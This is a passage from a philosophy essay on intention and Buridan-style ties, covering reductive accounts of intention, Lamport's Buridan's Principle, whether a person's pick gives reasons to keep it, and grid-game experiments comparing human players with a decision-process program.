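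If Mele is right, a person can be strongly inclined towards something without being settled on it, and a margin of 0.09 looks even less like an intention. Conversely, the man choosing between bookstores might be settled on A while the two pulls are exactly equal. This would be a motivational tie, which is more than a tie in preference, because he would feel no stronger pull towards either store. Sinhababu has to deny that anyone in a motivational tie intends one option rather than the other. It is hard to find an example that would persuade both sides, because we usually judge the strength of a person's pulls by what he goes on to do.

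### An added desire

Ridge tries to supply the missing steadiness by adding another desire. According to Tolvanen's summary of Ridge's view, a person intends to do something if she desires to do it, doesn't believe it is beyond her control, has no competing desire at least as strong, and desires not to deliberate about it further unless relevant new information comes to light. Ridge includes the last condition to answer Bratman, who argued that someone can have a strongest desire and still not regard the matter as settled.

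The desire to stop deliberating would help explain why the man doesn't reopen the question during the afternoon. It can't explain why he settled on A, because settling on B would also have ended his deliberation. Ridge requires that no competing desire be as strong, so he also rules out intentions in exact ties and, like Sinhababu, needs a drift in desire. If the drift reverses, the man's intention lapses even though he still wants to stop thinking about bookstores.

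Sinhababu objects that the added desire not to deliberate would feel different from settling on something. Desires direct attention towards whatever might satisfy or frustrate them. Someone locked out of his house, for example, starts to notice ways of getting in. A man who desired not to deliberate would watch his own thoughts for signs of deliberation and look for ways to stop it. People do this occasionally, when time is short and they tell themselves to stop second-guessing, but they usually stop without watching their thoughts in this way. Someone with a free afternoon may settle on an option and not care whether he thinks about the question again, and Ridge would have to say that he intends nothing.

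How much this damages Ridge's account depends on what he means by "desire". He counts a disposition to take the necessary means to something as a desire for it, so his desires need not direct anybody's attention. But if that is all a desire requires, the man's desire not to deliberate further is little more than a tendency not to reopen the question. Bratman had already described intention in terms of that tendency, so Ridge would have renamed the stability of intention without explaining it.

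Tolvanen knows of no direct reply by Sinhababu to Buridan cases, so he sketches one for him. A driver can reach San Francisco by Route 101 or Route 280 and finds them equally good. In Tolvanen's sketch, she forms a further desire to take Route 101. Tolvanen doesn't think the reductionist needs a special explanation of where this desire comes from, because Bratman can't explain why the driver forms an intention to take Route 101 either. Bratman himself expects such picks to be explained at some other level, perhaps in the brain. Tolvanen's point is fair, because both sides have to attribute the pick to something other than the driver's reasons.

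But the new desire fits badly with the rest of Sinhababu's theory. The driver wants to take Route 101 as a way of getting to San Francisco, which makes her desire instrumental. According to Tolvanen, Sinhababu's later work holds that an instrumental desire adds no motivation beyond that of the desire it comes from. Without this rule, a plan with many steps would motivate people more than a plan with few, just because it contained more things to want. The driver's desire to reach San Francisco supports both routes equally, so on this view her desire to take Route 101 could break the tie only if she wanted to take that route for its own sake.

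The driver also can't make herself want Route 101 for itself by deciding to want it. Sinhababu imagines Jane, a poor woman whom a rich and kind king has asked to marry him. She would like to marry him for his kindness, but she knows she would have refused him if he were a commoner. Wishing that she cared more about kindness doesn't make her care more. If the driver does come to want Route 101 for itself, that desire has to arise without her deciding to have it, and this proposal is then the same as the earlier one about a drift in desire.

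### A belief about what one will do

A belief can help keep the man to his pick. Sinhababu uses beliefs about the future to explain why one plan normally excludes another. In his example, Mike believes at eight in the morning that at noon he will form an intention to go to the library and will be able to go. Although at eight he has no desire to go, he won't seriously plan to be anywhere else at noon, just as someone who believes he won't be Pope at noon can't intend to issue a papal bull then.

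Sinhababu thinks a person usually arrives at such a belief by noticing what he intends and inferring that he will do it. The same inference could keep the man with the bookstores from changing his pick. At noon his desire for A drifts up, and the force towards A exceeds the force towards B by 0.09. He notices that he is going to A and concludes that at five he will be on that side of town. Then his desire for A falls back to 10. But he no longer believes that he will be in a position to visit B, so his desire for B fails Sinhababu's second condition and stops counting. This leaves a force of 9 towards A and none towards B, so he keeps his pick even after the drift that caused it has reversed.

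This is the most promising version of the reduction so far, but it works only if the belief is firm. Sinhababu says that Tanya's belief that she will take the job is firm because her intention is, and that her belief that she will order vodka is weaker. An intention based on a desire that was stronger by only 0.09 should support only a weak belief. When that desire weakens again, the man also loses his original evidence that he will go to A.

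He may still believe it because he knows that he tends to stick with what he has picked. That belief could help make itself true by stopping him from planning a visit to B. Such a loop is not absurd. People's belief that a bank is sound, for example, helps keep it sound by leading them to leave their savings there.

The loop doesn't help with the absent-minded man, who settles on A without believing that he will get there, but can still turn down a haircut near B because he has settled on A. Tolvanen raises a similar objection using Sinhababu's character Bridget, who intends to bounce in her chair but, because of a wizard's lie, thinks she is almost certainly sitting still. If only beliefs exclude rival plans, her intention should leave her free to intend something incompatible with bouncing. Tolvanen suggests that believing she will at least begin to bounce might be enough to exclude such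 plans. But an absent-minded man may not believe even that he will begin, since he may forget to try.

J. David Velleman goes further than Sinhababu and identifies the intention with the belief. On his view, to intend to go to A is to believe that one will, where the belief helps to bring about what it predicts. The belief can do this because people want to know what they are doing. Once the man expects to go to A, this desire favours going there, since at B he would be doing something he hadn't expected. If the desire adds a force of 2, the total is 11 for A against 9 for B, and a drift of a tenth can't reverse the order. Velleman can therefore explain why the man plans around A and leaves B alone. Sinhababu disputes Velleman's claim that forming an intention leaves nothing more to deliberate about, because Tanya forms one and then changes her mind.

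Velleman's account faces a difficulty at noon, because before the man settles on A, his evidence that he will go there is exactly as good as his evidence that he will go to B. By the standard that Dellsén and Sharadin apply to the donkey's beliefs about its hay, he can rationally believe at most that he will go to one store or the other.

A defender of Velleman can reply that the man doesn't need evidence in advance for this belief, because concluding that he will go to A will help to send him there and so make the conclusion true. But the same would hold if he concluded that he will go to B. On this view, he may adopt either belief but has no reason to adopt one rather than the other, so something else has to break the tie between them.

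### Intending only what one thinks one ought to do

Chislenko's *Intention and Normative Belief* (2016) also treats intention as a belief, but a belief about what one ought to do. On this view, to intend to go to the store is to believe that one ought to go. Buridan cases seem to refute this view, because Al-Ghazali's man can believe that he ought to take a date but has no apparent reason to believe that he ought to take the left one.

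Chislenko considers four natural replies. One could deny that such cases arise, concede that people can't resolve them, say that people select at random, or say that they take whichever option their attention falls on. He argues that none of these replies accounts for all the intentions people form in these cases.

His own solution is that the man decides to act non-intentionally. The man believes that he ought to let his activity run on, without intending to take either date, until one emerges as the one he ought to take. If his hand wanders to the left, the left date is now closer and reaching across for the other would be silly, so he comes to believe that he ought to take the left one. At each stage he believes that he ought to do what he intends, which is first to let his activity run on and then to take the left date.

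This account improves on Davidson's coin because the man doesn't have to select a ground. By the time he intends to take the left date, the options are no longer tied. It also predicts that his intention will be easy to change, since he prefers the left date only because it saves him an inch or two of reaching.

It is harder to apply at noon, when the man is sitting at his desk and moving his hand brings neither bookstore closer. Perhaps his thoughts wander to the bus to A, so that working out the journey to B would now take a little extra effort. He could believe that he ought to go to A because he has half planned the trip. A lift to B would easily outweigh such a small reason, which fits how readily he would accept one. But if someone asked him whether it would be a mistake to go to B, he would surely say no. He seems to believe only that he may go to either store.

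Chislenko extends his solution to options a person can't compare, such as caring for a sick mother or fighting in the resistance. No doubt some people have made that decision by letting the days pass at home until leaving was no longer an option. But a person can also decide in an evening to go, and start packing. Unless something that evening made her think she ought to go, it is hard to see which normative belief her intention could be.

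### Whether noise will break a tie in time

Several of these accounts rely on a cause that isn't a reason, such as a stray thought, a flicker of desire or a wandering hand. Nobody can guarantee that such a cause will always turn up before the donkey starves, as the computer scientist Leslie Lamport argued in *Buridan's Principle* (1984). According to his principle, no mechanism that has to give one of several separate answers to a continuously varying input can be guaranteed to do so within a fixed time.

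In the proof, one bale of hay is at position 0 and the other is at position 1. Let Aₜ(x) be the donkey's position at time t if it starts at x. If it starts at a bale it stays there, so Aₜ(0) = 0 and Aₜ(1) = 1. Lamport assumes that the donkey obeys continuous physical laws, so Aₜ(x) changes without jumps as x changes. As x goes from 0 to 1, Aₜ(x) must therefore pass through every value in between, so some starting points leave the donkey between the bales at time t. This holds for every t, including times by which the donkey has starved.

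A simple model shows why nobody finds dead donkeys between haystacks. Let y measure how far a person leans towards one option, from −1 to 1, and suppose that she acts when y reaches either end. Suppose also that a lean grows in proportion to its size:

dy/dt = ky

If she starts with a lean of y₀, she acts after a time of (1/k) ln(1/|y₀|). If k is 1 per second, she takes about 4.6 seconds to act from a lean of 0.01 and about 9.2 seconds from a lean of 0.0001. If her lean is exactly zero, she never acts. But if starting leans are spread evenly over the range, the chance that she is still undecided after t seconds is e⁻ᵏᵗ, or about 1 in 22,000 after ten seconds.

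Lamport says the chance of indecision in a well-designed circuit also falls exponentially with time. A computer has to decide repeatedly whether an outside device has signalled for attention. If it checks while the signal is changing, it can pass on an intermediate voltage, which some components treat as a 0 and others as a 1. It hardly matters whether the computer responds now or one instruction later, but it has to do one or the other. Engineers make failures rare by giving the circuit slightly longer to decide.

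People often reply to Lamport that noise will break the tie, as tiny vibrations knock a ball off a knife edge. He agrees that noise makes it impossible to starve a donkey on purpose, because nobody could keep the donkey balanced between the two options. But if a ball happens to land near the edge, a random vibration is as likely to stop it falling as to make it fall. Noise therefore can't guarantee a decision by a deadline.

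A fallback rule, such as "if you can't decide, take the left one", has a different problem. The shopper would have to decide whether she can't decide, which in Lamport's words "pushes the decision back one level". She could avoid this by always taking the left can, as long as she never has to judge whether it is too dented to take.

Lamport acknowledges that no experiment could show that a decision takes unlimited time, because a device that hasn't decided within a week might still decide within a year. In practice, his principle means that a decision may occasionally take much longer than expected. The delay matters little in a supermarket, but a driver at a railway crossing who hesitates over whether he can beat the train may stop on the track. Lamport doesn't know whether any real accidents have happened this way. The principle also depends on continuity, which is less certain in quantum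 physics, although he argues that one quantum device that seems to escape the principle doesn't.

In a comment on *Buridan's Principle*, Lamport recalls a psychology paper about how long people take to choose between two nearly equal alternatives. According to its formula, the time rose to infinity as the difference between the alternatives fell to zero. The author drew a finite curve through the data and never mentioned the infinity. This shows that a model of human choice can have the unbounded decision time Lamport describes, but it doesn't show that people get stuck at ties.

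None of this favours either side in the dispute about intention. Lamport's donkey gets stuck because it is a physical mechanism, whatever its reasons or states of mind. If intentions are separate states, the man still has to go from having no intention to having one, and the brain processes that take him there may be continuous too, like the donkey's walk. So the possibility that a drift in desire might come late is not an objection to Sinhababu. Noise also explains only which way the ball falls. If it falls to the left, it stays there because a table holds it up, and we still need to explain what in the man's psychology similarly keeps him with the option he picked.

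### Reduction or realisation

The strongest reductive account probably combines several of these proposals. A drift in desire leads the man to favour A, his belief that he will go there rules out B, and each arrangement he makes strengthens the case for A. His desire also directs his attention to buses, and Sinhababu uses this kind of effect to explain why people reason from their intentions to the means. Suppose the man's beliefs and desires together control his conduct, resist small changes and guide his planning. A critic could still say that the account describes how a human being comes to have an intention without showing that an intention is nothing more than beliefs and desires.

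Sinhababu says his three conditions are sufficient for intending and describe how intention is "psychologically realized" in human beings, but he doesn't offer them as an analysis of the concept. He allows that angels or aliens could have intentions composed of something else, and he agrees with Bratman that people could build artificial intelligences whose intentions aren't composed of beliefs and desires. On this view, an intention is whatever plays a certain role, and in humans a desire plays that role with the help of beliefs.

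That concession doesn't rule out a reduction for humans. Physicists assign a temperature to the radiation in empty space, where there are no molecules, but still treat the temperature of a gas as nothing more than the motion of its molecules. Similarly, the shopper's intentions could consist entirely of her beliefs and desires even if an alien had intentions of another kind.

The third condition is a more serious difficulty. Sinhababu uses it to exclude people who have the right desire and belief but haven't yet put them together. Two people could therefore share the desire and belief while only one has the intention. The reductionist can say that the difference lies in how the desire and belief are related, and a reduction can legitimately include such relations. But he then has to say what the relation is without mentioning intention.

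Tolvanen thinks this leaves Sinhababu with a dilemma. If the third condition means only that the strongest motivation wins, the account is reductive, but Sinhababu has to answer Mele's case of Alan and the old objections to identifying intention with the strongest motivation. If the condition can be met by anything in a person's psychology that would lead from the desire and belief to action, then a separate planning state could be part of what meets it. Bratman could accept that version of the account, because it would describe some of what goes into an intention and leave the rest open.

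Sinhababu mainly argues that his view is simpler. Everyone already accepts that desires motivate people and direct their attention, so if those facts explain what intentions do, we don't need to posit another state. This is a good argument if the explanation works. The hardest case for it is the man who has just put down the phone, because he has made no promises yet and his desires to go to the two stores are equally strong again. If people in his position tend to waver, Sinhababu has correctly predicted something that Bratman's account would not lead us to expect. If they keep to A, even when they are too absent-minded to be confident of getting there, the reductionist needs another belief or desire to explain why, and evidence for it besides the fact that they kept to A.

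## Whether a pick gives the person who made it a reason to keep to it

After his phone call, the man asks how to get to bookstore A and doesn't think again about B. Perhaps settling on A has given him a reason to prefer it. If picks gave people reasons of this kind, keeping to a pick would be rational in the same way as acting on any other reason. But deciding seems too easy a way to get a reason.

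### Deciding as a source of reasons

Suppose the shopper decides to drive forty miles for a can of soup that the shop next door also sells. She has no good reason to make the trip. If deciding gave her one, she could make the trip, or any other foolish act, more reasonable just by deciding on it. Philosophers call this the bootstrapping objection. Broome (2001) uses it in *Are intentions reasons?* to argue that intentions are not reasons.

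Mintoff thinks that intending to do something can sometimes make it rational. In an example he takes from Sobel, someone offers you a nickel if you now intend to hand him a red pencil in five minutes. You get the nickel at once and keep it even if you never hand over the pencil. Before the offer, you had a slight reason not to hand it over. But it seems a rational person could form the intention and take the nickel. Since a rational person doesn't intend to do irrational things, Mintoff concludes that handing over the pencil has become rational.

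The same reasoning would apply to much worse acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* describes Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, in which a billionaire will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight, you intend to drink a toxin the next afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day. The money arrives hours before you are due to drink, so by then drinking would bring you only the illness. It is hard to believe that your intention the night before makes drinking sensible. Anyone who accepts Mintoff's conclusion about the pencil has to accept it here too, explain why it matters how bad the act is for you, or deny that a clear-headed person could form either intention.

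Even in a tie, settling on an option does not seem to give a person a reason to keep to it. The idea looks less objectionable here, because the man was already free to go to either bookstore. If settling on A gave him a reason to go there, it would only turn a trip he could reasonably make into one he should make, rather than a foolish trip into a sensible one. But in an exact tie, the slightest reason makes one option better, so a shopper who has settled on the left can would be making a small mistake if she took the right one, even if switching took no effort. She doesn't care which can she gets, so it is difficult to see what the mistake would be.

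### When switching is simply worse

Switching usually has some downside. Suppose the man values a visit to either bookstore at 10, and having to look up another bus would lower the value of switching by 0.1. Staying with A is then worth 10, and switching to B is worth 10 − 0.1 = 9.9. Because the tie was exact, any downside to switching that he cares about makes staying strictly better. He doesn't need an extra reason to stay with A or any special respect for his own decisions.

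The drawbacks of switching often grow as a person acts on a plan. Bratman (2017), in *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time*, calls this a snowball effect and gives the example of buying a nonrefundable plane ticket. The traveller has spent that money either way, but going somewhere else would mean buying a second ticket. Other people may rely on the plan too, as the man's friend does. In an example from Altner (2021), in *A counterfactual account of diachronic structural rationality*, Ann tells her colleague Bob that she is going to South Korea, and he takes his own vacation at about the same time so that he won't be alone in the office. Ann may have picked her dates arbitrarily, but changing them now would upset his plans.

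Mintoff quotes a list of other indirect effects that Bratman considered without endorsing. A person might want to stick to her decisions, or want other people to think of her as steadfast. She might also treat her earlier intention as evidence that her reasons favour what she intended. Treating her intention as evidence makes sense if she once weighed the options carefully and has forgotten the details, but not if she picked, because her reasons then favoured neither option.

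In an exact tie, these ordinary reasons seem to give a person all the steadiness she needs. An intention that made the man refuse his colleague's lift to B just after noon would only hinder him. If switching would leave him worse off, his preferences already favour staying. If it wouldn't, he can switch to B and back again and still end up with a visit worth 10.

### Switching between unrankable options

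The would-be lawyer is not so well protected. She can't rank law (A) against music (B), so she can't value both at 10, but we can still subtract a cost from either. Suppose each change of mind costs her 0.1 in fees and lost time. She signs with the law firm and then considers switching to music, which would leave her with B − 0.1. A small improvement to one career didn't make her prefer it, and in the same way a small loss need not make music worse than law. She may therefore switch. Once she has B − 0.1, she may switch back for the same reason:

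A → B − 0.1 → A − 0.2

She now has law with two sets of fees, which she ranks below the law career she started with. Yet she never switched to an option she ranked below the one she was leaving. After fifty such round trips, she would have lost 10, and the next switch would still look no worse than staying.

A single change of mind can cause a loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Broome's discussion of Abraham, whom God has told to sacrifice his son Isaac. Broome assumes that submitting to God and saving Isaac are too different for Abraham to weigh one against the other. Abraham may therefore set out for the mountain. At its foot, he may also turn back, because saving Isaac is still not worse than submitting to God. But by then he has badly damaged the trust between himself and his son, so he would have done better never to have set out. Similarly, if the lawyer switches to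 music only once, she ends up with B − 0.1 when she could have had B.

The case for a separate, stable state of intention is therefore stronger for unrankable options than for exact ties. When two options are exactly tied, the trouble or expense of switching is enough reason for a rational person to keep her pick, but when she can't rank them, she may rationally switch despite it. If she sensibly stays with the law firm anyway, we need something else to explain why.

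A reductionist could suggest that she follows a rule never to take an option that is worse than one she has already turned down. That rule would stop her from switching to music, because B − 0.1 is worse than B, which she turned down when she signed with the law firm. She can follow it by remembering her earlier options, without remembering any intention. But her ranking of the options now open to her gives her no reason to follow the rule. The rule also wouldn't stop her from changing her mind every day if switching didn't make either option worse.

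Bratman thinks that changing one's mind in this way can be a failing even when one loses nothing by it. He uses Sartre's example of a young man who must choose between staying with his mother and leaving to fight with the Free French. The young man decides to stay, then reconsiders and decides to fight, although he still can't rank the two. Bratman calls this "brute shuffling" and credits Broome with the problem. Each time, the young man acts on something he values and believes that nothing outweighs it, so we can find fault with him only by looking at his two decisions together.

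### Dropping an intention without a reason

Broome holds that a person must carry out her intention unless she repudiates it, but that the intention gives her no reason to carry it out. She may also repudiate it without any reason. He compares this to the relation between ends and means. If someone intends an end and believes that a certain step is necessary for it, rationality requires her to intend that step. She doesn't thereby have a reason to take the step, since the end may not be worth pursuing and she could give it up instead.

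Altner examines a more exact version from Broome's 2013 book *Rationality Through Reasoning*. If a person intends to do something, then later she must either still intend to do it or be reconsidering whether to do it, unless in the meantime she has reconsidered the question, come to believe that she has done the thing, or come to believe that she can't. This rule makes some forgetting irrational. The man breaks it if he settles on A and has lost that intention by two o'clock without reopening the question, but not if he reopens the question and then picks B.

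Altner objects that this leaves people free to shuffle. His example is Sartre's student, whom he calls Paula. In the morning she intends to join the resistance, but by evening she regrets leaving her mother and decides to stay. The next day she feels she is betraying her political ideals and reconsiders again. She could go on like this until she can no longer do either, without breaking Broome's rule.

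Altner considers the reply that endless deliberation is wasteful, so Paula ought to stop reconsidering. But she should think again if her mother's health suddenly gets worse. Altner thinks that if she has to keep checking for such changes, she hasn't settled the question. He exaggerates the problem, because people often notice important news without watching for it, and he himself accepts that habits and feelings can prompt a person to reconsider.

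His own proposal is that a person should reconsider in the light of new information only if it would have changed her overall assessment when she first deliberated. A collapse in the mother's health could pass this test, but a familiar pang of regret would not. The proposal also separates exact ties from unrankable options. An offer of a lift to bookstore B would have made the man prefer B at noon, so he may reconsider if he gets one later. An extra $500 would not have made the other woman prefer law to music, so she has no reason to reopen the question when the firm offers it. Her intention is therefore more stable than his, and she also has more to lose from switching.

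Broome could still reject the proposal. Altner assumes that an act of will should be enough to resolve a dilemma, and he uses this assumption to argue for a requirement that would make it enough. Someone who thinks Paula may change her mind as often as she likes will reject that assumption. She may be unwise to keep changing her mind, but that need not make her irrational.

### Habits and self-governance

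Richard Holton, in *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* (2009), defends the stability of intentions by appealing to habits. People have limited time to deliberate, and they would waste much of it if they kept reopening settled questions. It is therefore reasonable to have a habit of leaving such questions alone, and to act on that habit even when reconsidering would have done no harm. This explains the phone call well. The man looks for the bus to A because he doesn't ask again which store to visit, and he needs no new reason to prefer A.

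But the habit can't help someone who has already reopened the question. Bratman agrees that it is often sensible not to reconsider, but he points out that people do reconsider their resolutions, and he wants to explain how they can still keep to them. A habit might have kept Sartre's young man from reopening the question, but now that he has, it gives him no reason to stay with his mother. Altner also complains that Holton's rules of thumb don't settle when a reason to reconsider is decisive. That seems less serious, since a rule of thumb can be useful without covering every case.

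Bratman appeals to self-governance. A person governs herself at a given moment when her choice fits what she cares about. To govern herself over time, he thinks, she must also connect her plans, making today's with tomorrow's in mind and tomorrow's as a continuation of today's. He compares this with people acting together. When several generations build a cathedral, the later builders continue what the earlier ones began, although the earlier ones can't respond to them. The young man who shuffles governs himself at each moment, but his second decision doesn't continue what he began with his first.

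Bratman thinks a person can change plans without a complete breakdown in self-governance. A law student who switches from criminal law to tort law is still carrying out her plan to earn a law degree. The young man might similarly keep to a broader plan to respect his duties of loyalty. But Bratman thinks he still governs himself less fully than he could have by staying with his mother.

On this view, the young man keeps to his decision partly because he cares about governing his own life over time. Bratman doesn't think valuing steadfastness would be enough, since that could be merely a liking for mental tidiness. He also tries to avoid the conclusion that you should drink the toxin. If you drank it, you would regret it later, whereas someone who resolved to have only one glass of wine at a party and kept to it would be glad afterwards. Bratman counts these later attitudes as part of the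 plan, so caring about self-governance doesn't support drinking the toxin.

The reductionist could use part of this account. Bratman says that to have an end is to have a concern for something, and not merely as a means, and he distinguishes this from intending it. Sinhababu could call such a concern a desire. Bratman would then be explaining why people keep to their plans partly by what they desire. That wouldn't reduce plans to desires, because a person who wants to carry on with her plans must already have them.

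Another problem is that, as Bratman admits, the concern may fail to tip the balance between options that can't be compared, just as the extra $500 did. The young man could care about governing himself over time and still find that staying with his mother is no better than fighting. The concern may also fail to tip the balance for Abraham and the lawyer. In an exact tie it would be decisive however weak it was, but there the trouble of switching is usually reason enough to keep to the pick.

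### Creating a reason by committing oneself

Chang thinks people can create reasons, but only in some cases. In *Hard Choices*, Chang (2017) distinguishes given reasons, which come from facts or desires, from reasons that come from a person's own will. When a person's given reasons for philosophy and for law are on a par, she can commit herself to the intellectual excitement of philosophy, and she may then have most reason to become a philosopher. In *Commitment, Reasons, and the Will*, Chang (2013) contrasts such commitments with promises. A promise gives someone a reason because of an existing norm that people should keep their promises, whereas a commitment to a loved one itself makes certain considerations reasons.

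This view avoids the worst consequences of bootstrapping. Chang lets the will add reasons only when the given reasons are on a par, so committing to murder cannot make it reasonable. But it is unclear why a commitment should settle the choice when a raise of $500 does not. Chang could say that the commitment matters more to the person than the money does, or that a reason created by committing to an option doesn't work like an improvement to that option.

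Even if Chang is right, most picks don't create reasons in this way. She thinks people should flip a coin between equally good options. When options are on a par, a person may commit to one or drift into it because it is safe or would please their parents. Chang considers both responses rational, and remarks, "Law schools are populated with drifters." A drifter who picks law doesn't create a new reason to stay with it.

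Chang also allows that a person can undo a commitment a moment later if she can no longer put herself behind it. A commitment to philosophy can explain why someone should choose philosophy over law while she has it, but not why she should still have it tomorrow. Sartre's young man could commit himself to his mother on Monday and to the Free French on Tuesday. Chang denies that commitment can be understood in terms of intentions or plans, so her view doesn't directly support Bratman's and may require a further state of mind besides intention.

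Many people would still be uncomfortable with someone who settled on a career for no reason. Chang herself thinks it would be irrational to choose between philosophy and law by tossing a coin. In *Hard Choices and Ultimate Ends* (2024), Costella argues that a choice is hard when the person has no overall reason to take one option rather than another and the options are ultimate ends, which are things a person pursues for their own sake. The shopper wants a can for the soup in it, whereas a musician may want to play music whether or not it leads to anything else.

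Costella uses this account to explain why arbitrary choice seems impermissible in hard cases. However, she rules out only one form, which she calls plumping, and allows another, which she calls picking, so her objection can't be to arbitrariness as such. Both would count as picking in Ullmann-Margalit's broader sense. If Costella is right about ultimate ends, her view also explains why keeping to a pick matters more for careers than for cans. A person needs years to pursue a life in music, however she came to take it up.

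### Whether anyone has to keep to a pick

Some philosophers think people need no separate requirement to keep to their picks. Niko Kolodny, in *Why Be Rational?* (2005), doubts that people have any reason to make their attitudes coherent just for the sake of coherence. On his account, to call someone irrational is to point out that, as she sees it, she has reason to think or act differently. If the man shuffles between bookstores until both have closed, he has ignored his own reason to get a book, but if he changes his mind once and loses nothing, we have nothing to criticise, which seems right for exact ties.

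Abraham is a harder case for this view. He could set out and turn back without ever acting against the balance of his reasons, and still do worse than if he had stayed at home. A follower of Kolodny could reply that Abraham had an ordinary reason to think ahead. He knew that turning back halfway would hurt Isaac, so he should not have set out until he was fairly sure he would go through with it. This is good advice, but it doesn't help someone who was sure in the morning and reconsiders at the foot of the mountain.

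Sergio Tenenbaum also does without a special requirement to keep to past intentions, but he looks at a person's activity as a whole. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an example about writing a book, from his work with Diana Raffman. No single hour of work is essential to the book, and in many hours the writer would prefer to do something else. But if she did something else every time she preferred to, she would never write the book. She would have failed to carry out her project even though no particular hour off was a mistake.

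The same idea can explain what is wrong with endless shuffling. If the young man keeps changing his mind until the war is over, he has failed both to look after his mother and to fight, and we can see this without requiring him to keep to his first decision. If he changes his mind only once and then fights for four years, he hardly seems to have done anything wrong. Bratman has to say that the young man governed himself less fully than he might have, although Bratman also accepts that a new project can sometimes replace an old one. On this point, Tenenbaum's approach seems closer to what most people would think. It is less helpful with Abraham, who can do lasting damage by changing his mind once.

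Bratman could be right that intentions are separate from beliefs and desires even if Kolodny and Tenenbaum are right about all this. Even if the young man is free to change his mind, he has to stop changing it at some point if he is going to look after his mother or fight, and his ranking of the two won't make him stop. But philosophers who reject a requirement to keep to a pick lose the argument that only a separate state of intention could bind a person to what she picked. They can still argue that people's picks are steadier than their beliefs and desires would make them, but they would need evidence of how people behave when switching has no downside.

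## Experiments on people and language models choosing between equal options

People tend to stick with the option they picked even when they would lose nothing by switching, at least in a simple computer game. Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Intention beyond desire*, based the game on Buridan's ass. They found behaviour that desires and beliefs alone would not predict, and concluded that intention is a distinct mental state. A reductionist can accept most of their results and still dispute that conclusion, because the program they compared people with had very few desires.

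### Two restaurants on a grid

The player uses the arrow keys to steer a hungry character around a 15 × 15 grid. Two restaurants are equally far from the starting square, and the player has to reach either one in as few steps as possible. The instructions never mention intentions or commitment. Cheng and colleagues designed the task so that sticking with a choice never helped and sometimes slowed the player down, so anyone who stuck with one did so unprompted.

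For comparison, the researchers had a program play the same games. The program was a Markov decision process, a standard model of an agent that always takes the action with the highest expected total reward. It was rewarded only for reaching a restaurant efficiently, and it kept no record of which restaurant it had been heading for. They added some noise to its moves to mimic human slips, without favouring either restaurant.

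In Experiment 1, 50 students at Zhejiang University played ten rounds each. They knew that at every step the character had a 10 percent chance of drifting to a neighbouring square instead of going where they steered it. In the first nine rounds the drifts were random. In the tenth, the researchers staged a drift that pushed the character the opposite way as soon as the player moved towards one restaurant and away from the other.

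Suppose both restaurants are eight steps away and the player presses the left key. She lands one square to the right instead, so the left restaurant is now nine steps away and the right one seven. Of the 50 players, 35 still went on to the restaurant they had first headed for. The program never did so in 50 runs. When the researchers asked afterwards, none of the players had noticed anything odd about the last round.

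By then the player was no longer in a Buridan case, because one restaurant was two steps closer. But two extra key presses are a small difference. If the players didn't care about it, the restaurants were still tied for them, and an agent with no memory of its pick would have gone to each about half the time. Thirty-five out of 50 is reliably more than half. However, when Cheng, Zhu and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Spontaneous coordination with self-commitment* with 50 new players, each alone in a private room, only 28 kept to their first restaurant. That is a lot if the players cared about the two steps, but about what coin tosses would give if they didn't.

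This problem does not arise when a drift leaves the character equally far from both restaurants. A few of the random drifts in Experiment 1 did this, and players then went to the restaurant they had first headed for in 30 of 41 cases, compared with 26 of 52 for the program. In Experiment 2a, 20 people played on grids with barriers, and in the last round the researchers had the game push the character back to a square equally far from both restaurants. Nineteen of the 20 still went to their original restaurant, compared with 11 of 20 runs of the program.

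Of these experiments, this one comes closest to the situation of the man with the bookstores when he puts down the phone. The player has picked, nothing has come of it yet, and the options are still equal. But the experiment is small, with one such round per person, and the pick had to last for seconds instead of an afternoon. The player's finger was also already on the key, so pressing it again may have been easiest.

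### Avoiding a path that leaves both options open

In most of Experiment 2a, the researchers arranged the barriers so that the player came to a fork. One branch led to only one restaurant, while the other still allowed her to reach either. The branches were equally long, so the program took each about half the time.

People's choices depended on how far they had walked before they reached the fork. They took the branch to a single restaurant 65 percent of the time when the fork was two steps from the start, 86 percent at four steps, and 80 percent at six. When the fork was at the start or one step away, they took that branch slightly less than half the time, but the difference from half could have been due to chance.

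Experiment 2b repeated the test online with 61 new people, and the researchers registered their plans in advance. With the fork four steps away, players took the branch to a single restaurant 64 percent of the time. With the fork at the very start, they did so only 34 percent of the time, which was now reliably below half. About half the players were in a control group that saw the same barriers, but with each restaurant moved slightly so that both branches led to both restaurants. This group took each branch about half the time at both fork positions, so the shape of the fork doesn't explain the result.

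Cheng and colleagues compare the players to Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he couldn't steer towards the Sirens. They think people keep their options open until they decide, and then prefer a path that rules out the alternative. This goes beyond what Bratman's theory requires, because someone who is settled on the left restaurant can get there just as quickly by a path that keeps both options open. The researchers note that Bratman treats binding oneself as a special case.

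The result is hard to explain on Sinhababu's account, on which a person's desires fluctuate and her intentions may change with them. A player who expects her desires to change soon does better to take the open branch, because it lets her act on the new desire. That would explain why people preferred the open branch at the start, but not why they avoided it four steps later. Ridge's account, which adds a desire not to deliberate further, fits better, because the branch to a single restaurant leaves a player nothing to deliberate about. Ridge would have to say that people acquire this desire within about four key presses, but Bratman has to say much the same about intention, so the result doesn't favor either account over the other.

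In Experiment 3, 20 people played a game like Pac-Man, in which they had to eat as many dots as they could in a given time. There were always two dots on the grid. When a player reached one, it disappeared and a new one appeared somewhere else. Suppose a player goes to dot A and leaves dot B for later. As she reaches A, dot C appears, exactly as far from her as B. Players went to the old dot more often than to the new one. They also set off sooner when going to the old dot, after 353 milliseconds on average instead of 405.

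Players sometimes went to the old dot even when it was clearly the worse choice. They chose it 17 percent of the time when it was five steps farther away than the new dot, but chose the new dot only 4 percent of the time when that one was five steps farther away. Cheng and colleagues infer that people had already planned to go to B while on their way to A.

But B had also been on the screen longer than C. The player had already had time to plan a route to B, whereas she first had to notice C. That alone could explain a delay of a twentieth of a second, and perhaps some of the preference. We can rule out that players went to B because picking it had made them like it more, since they had just picked A instead.

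Zhai, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *The development of commitment*, gave a shorter version of the dot game to 25 five-year-olds and 25 six-year-olds in Hangzhou. The six-year-olds went to the old dot in 56.6 percent of trials, almost exactly as often as adults. The five-year-olds did so in 44.2 percent, slightly favouring the new dot. If the six-year-olds and adults favoured the old dot merely because it had been there longer, the five-year-olds should have favoured it too, unless they find a dot that has just appeared especially hard to ignore.

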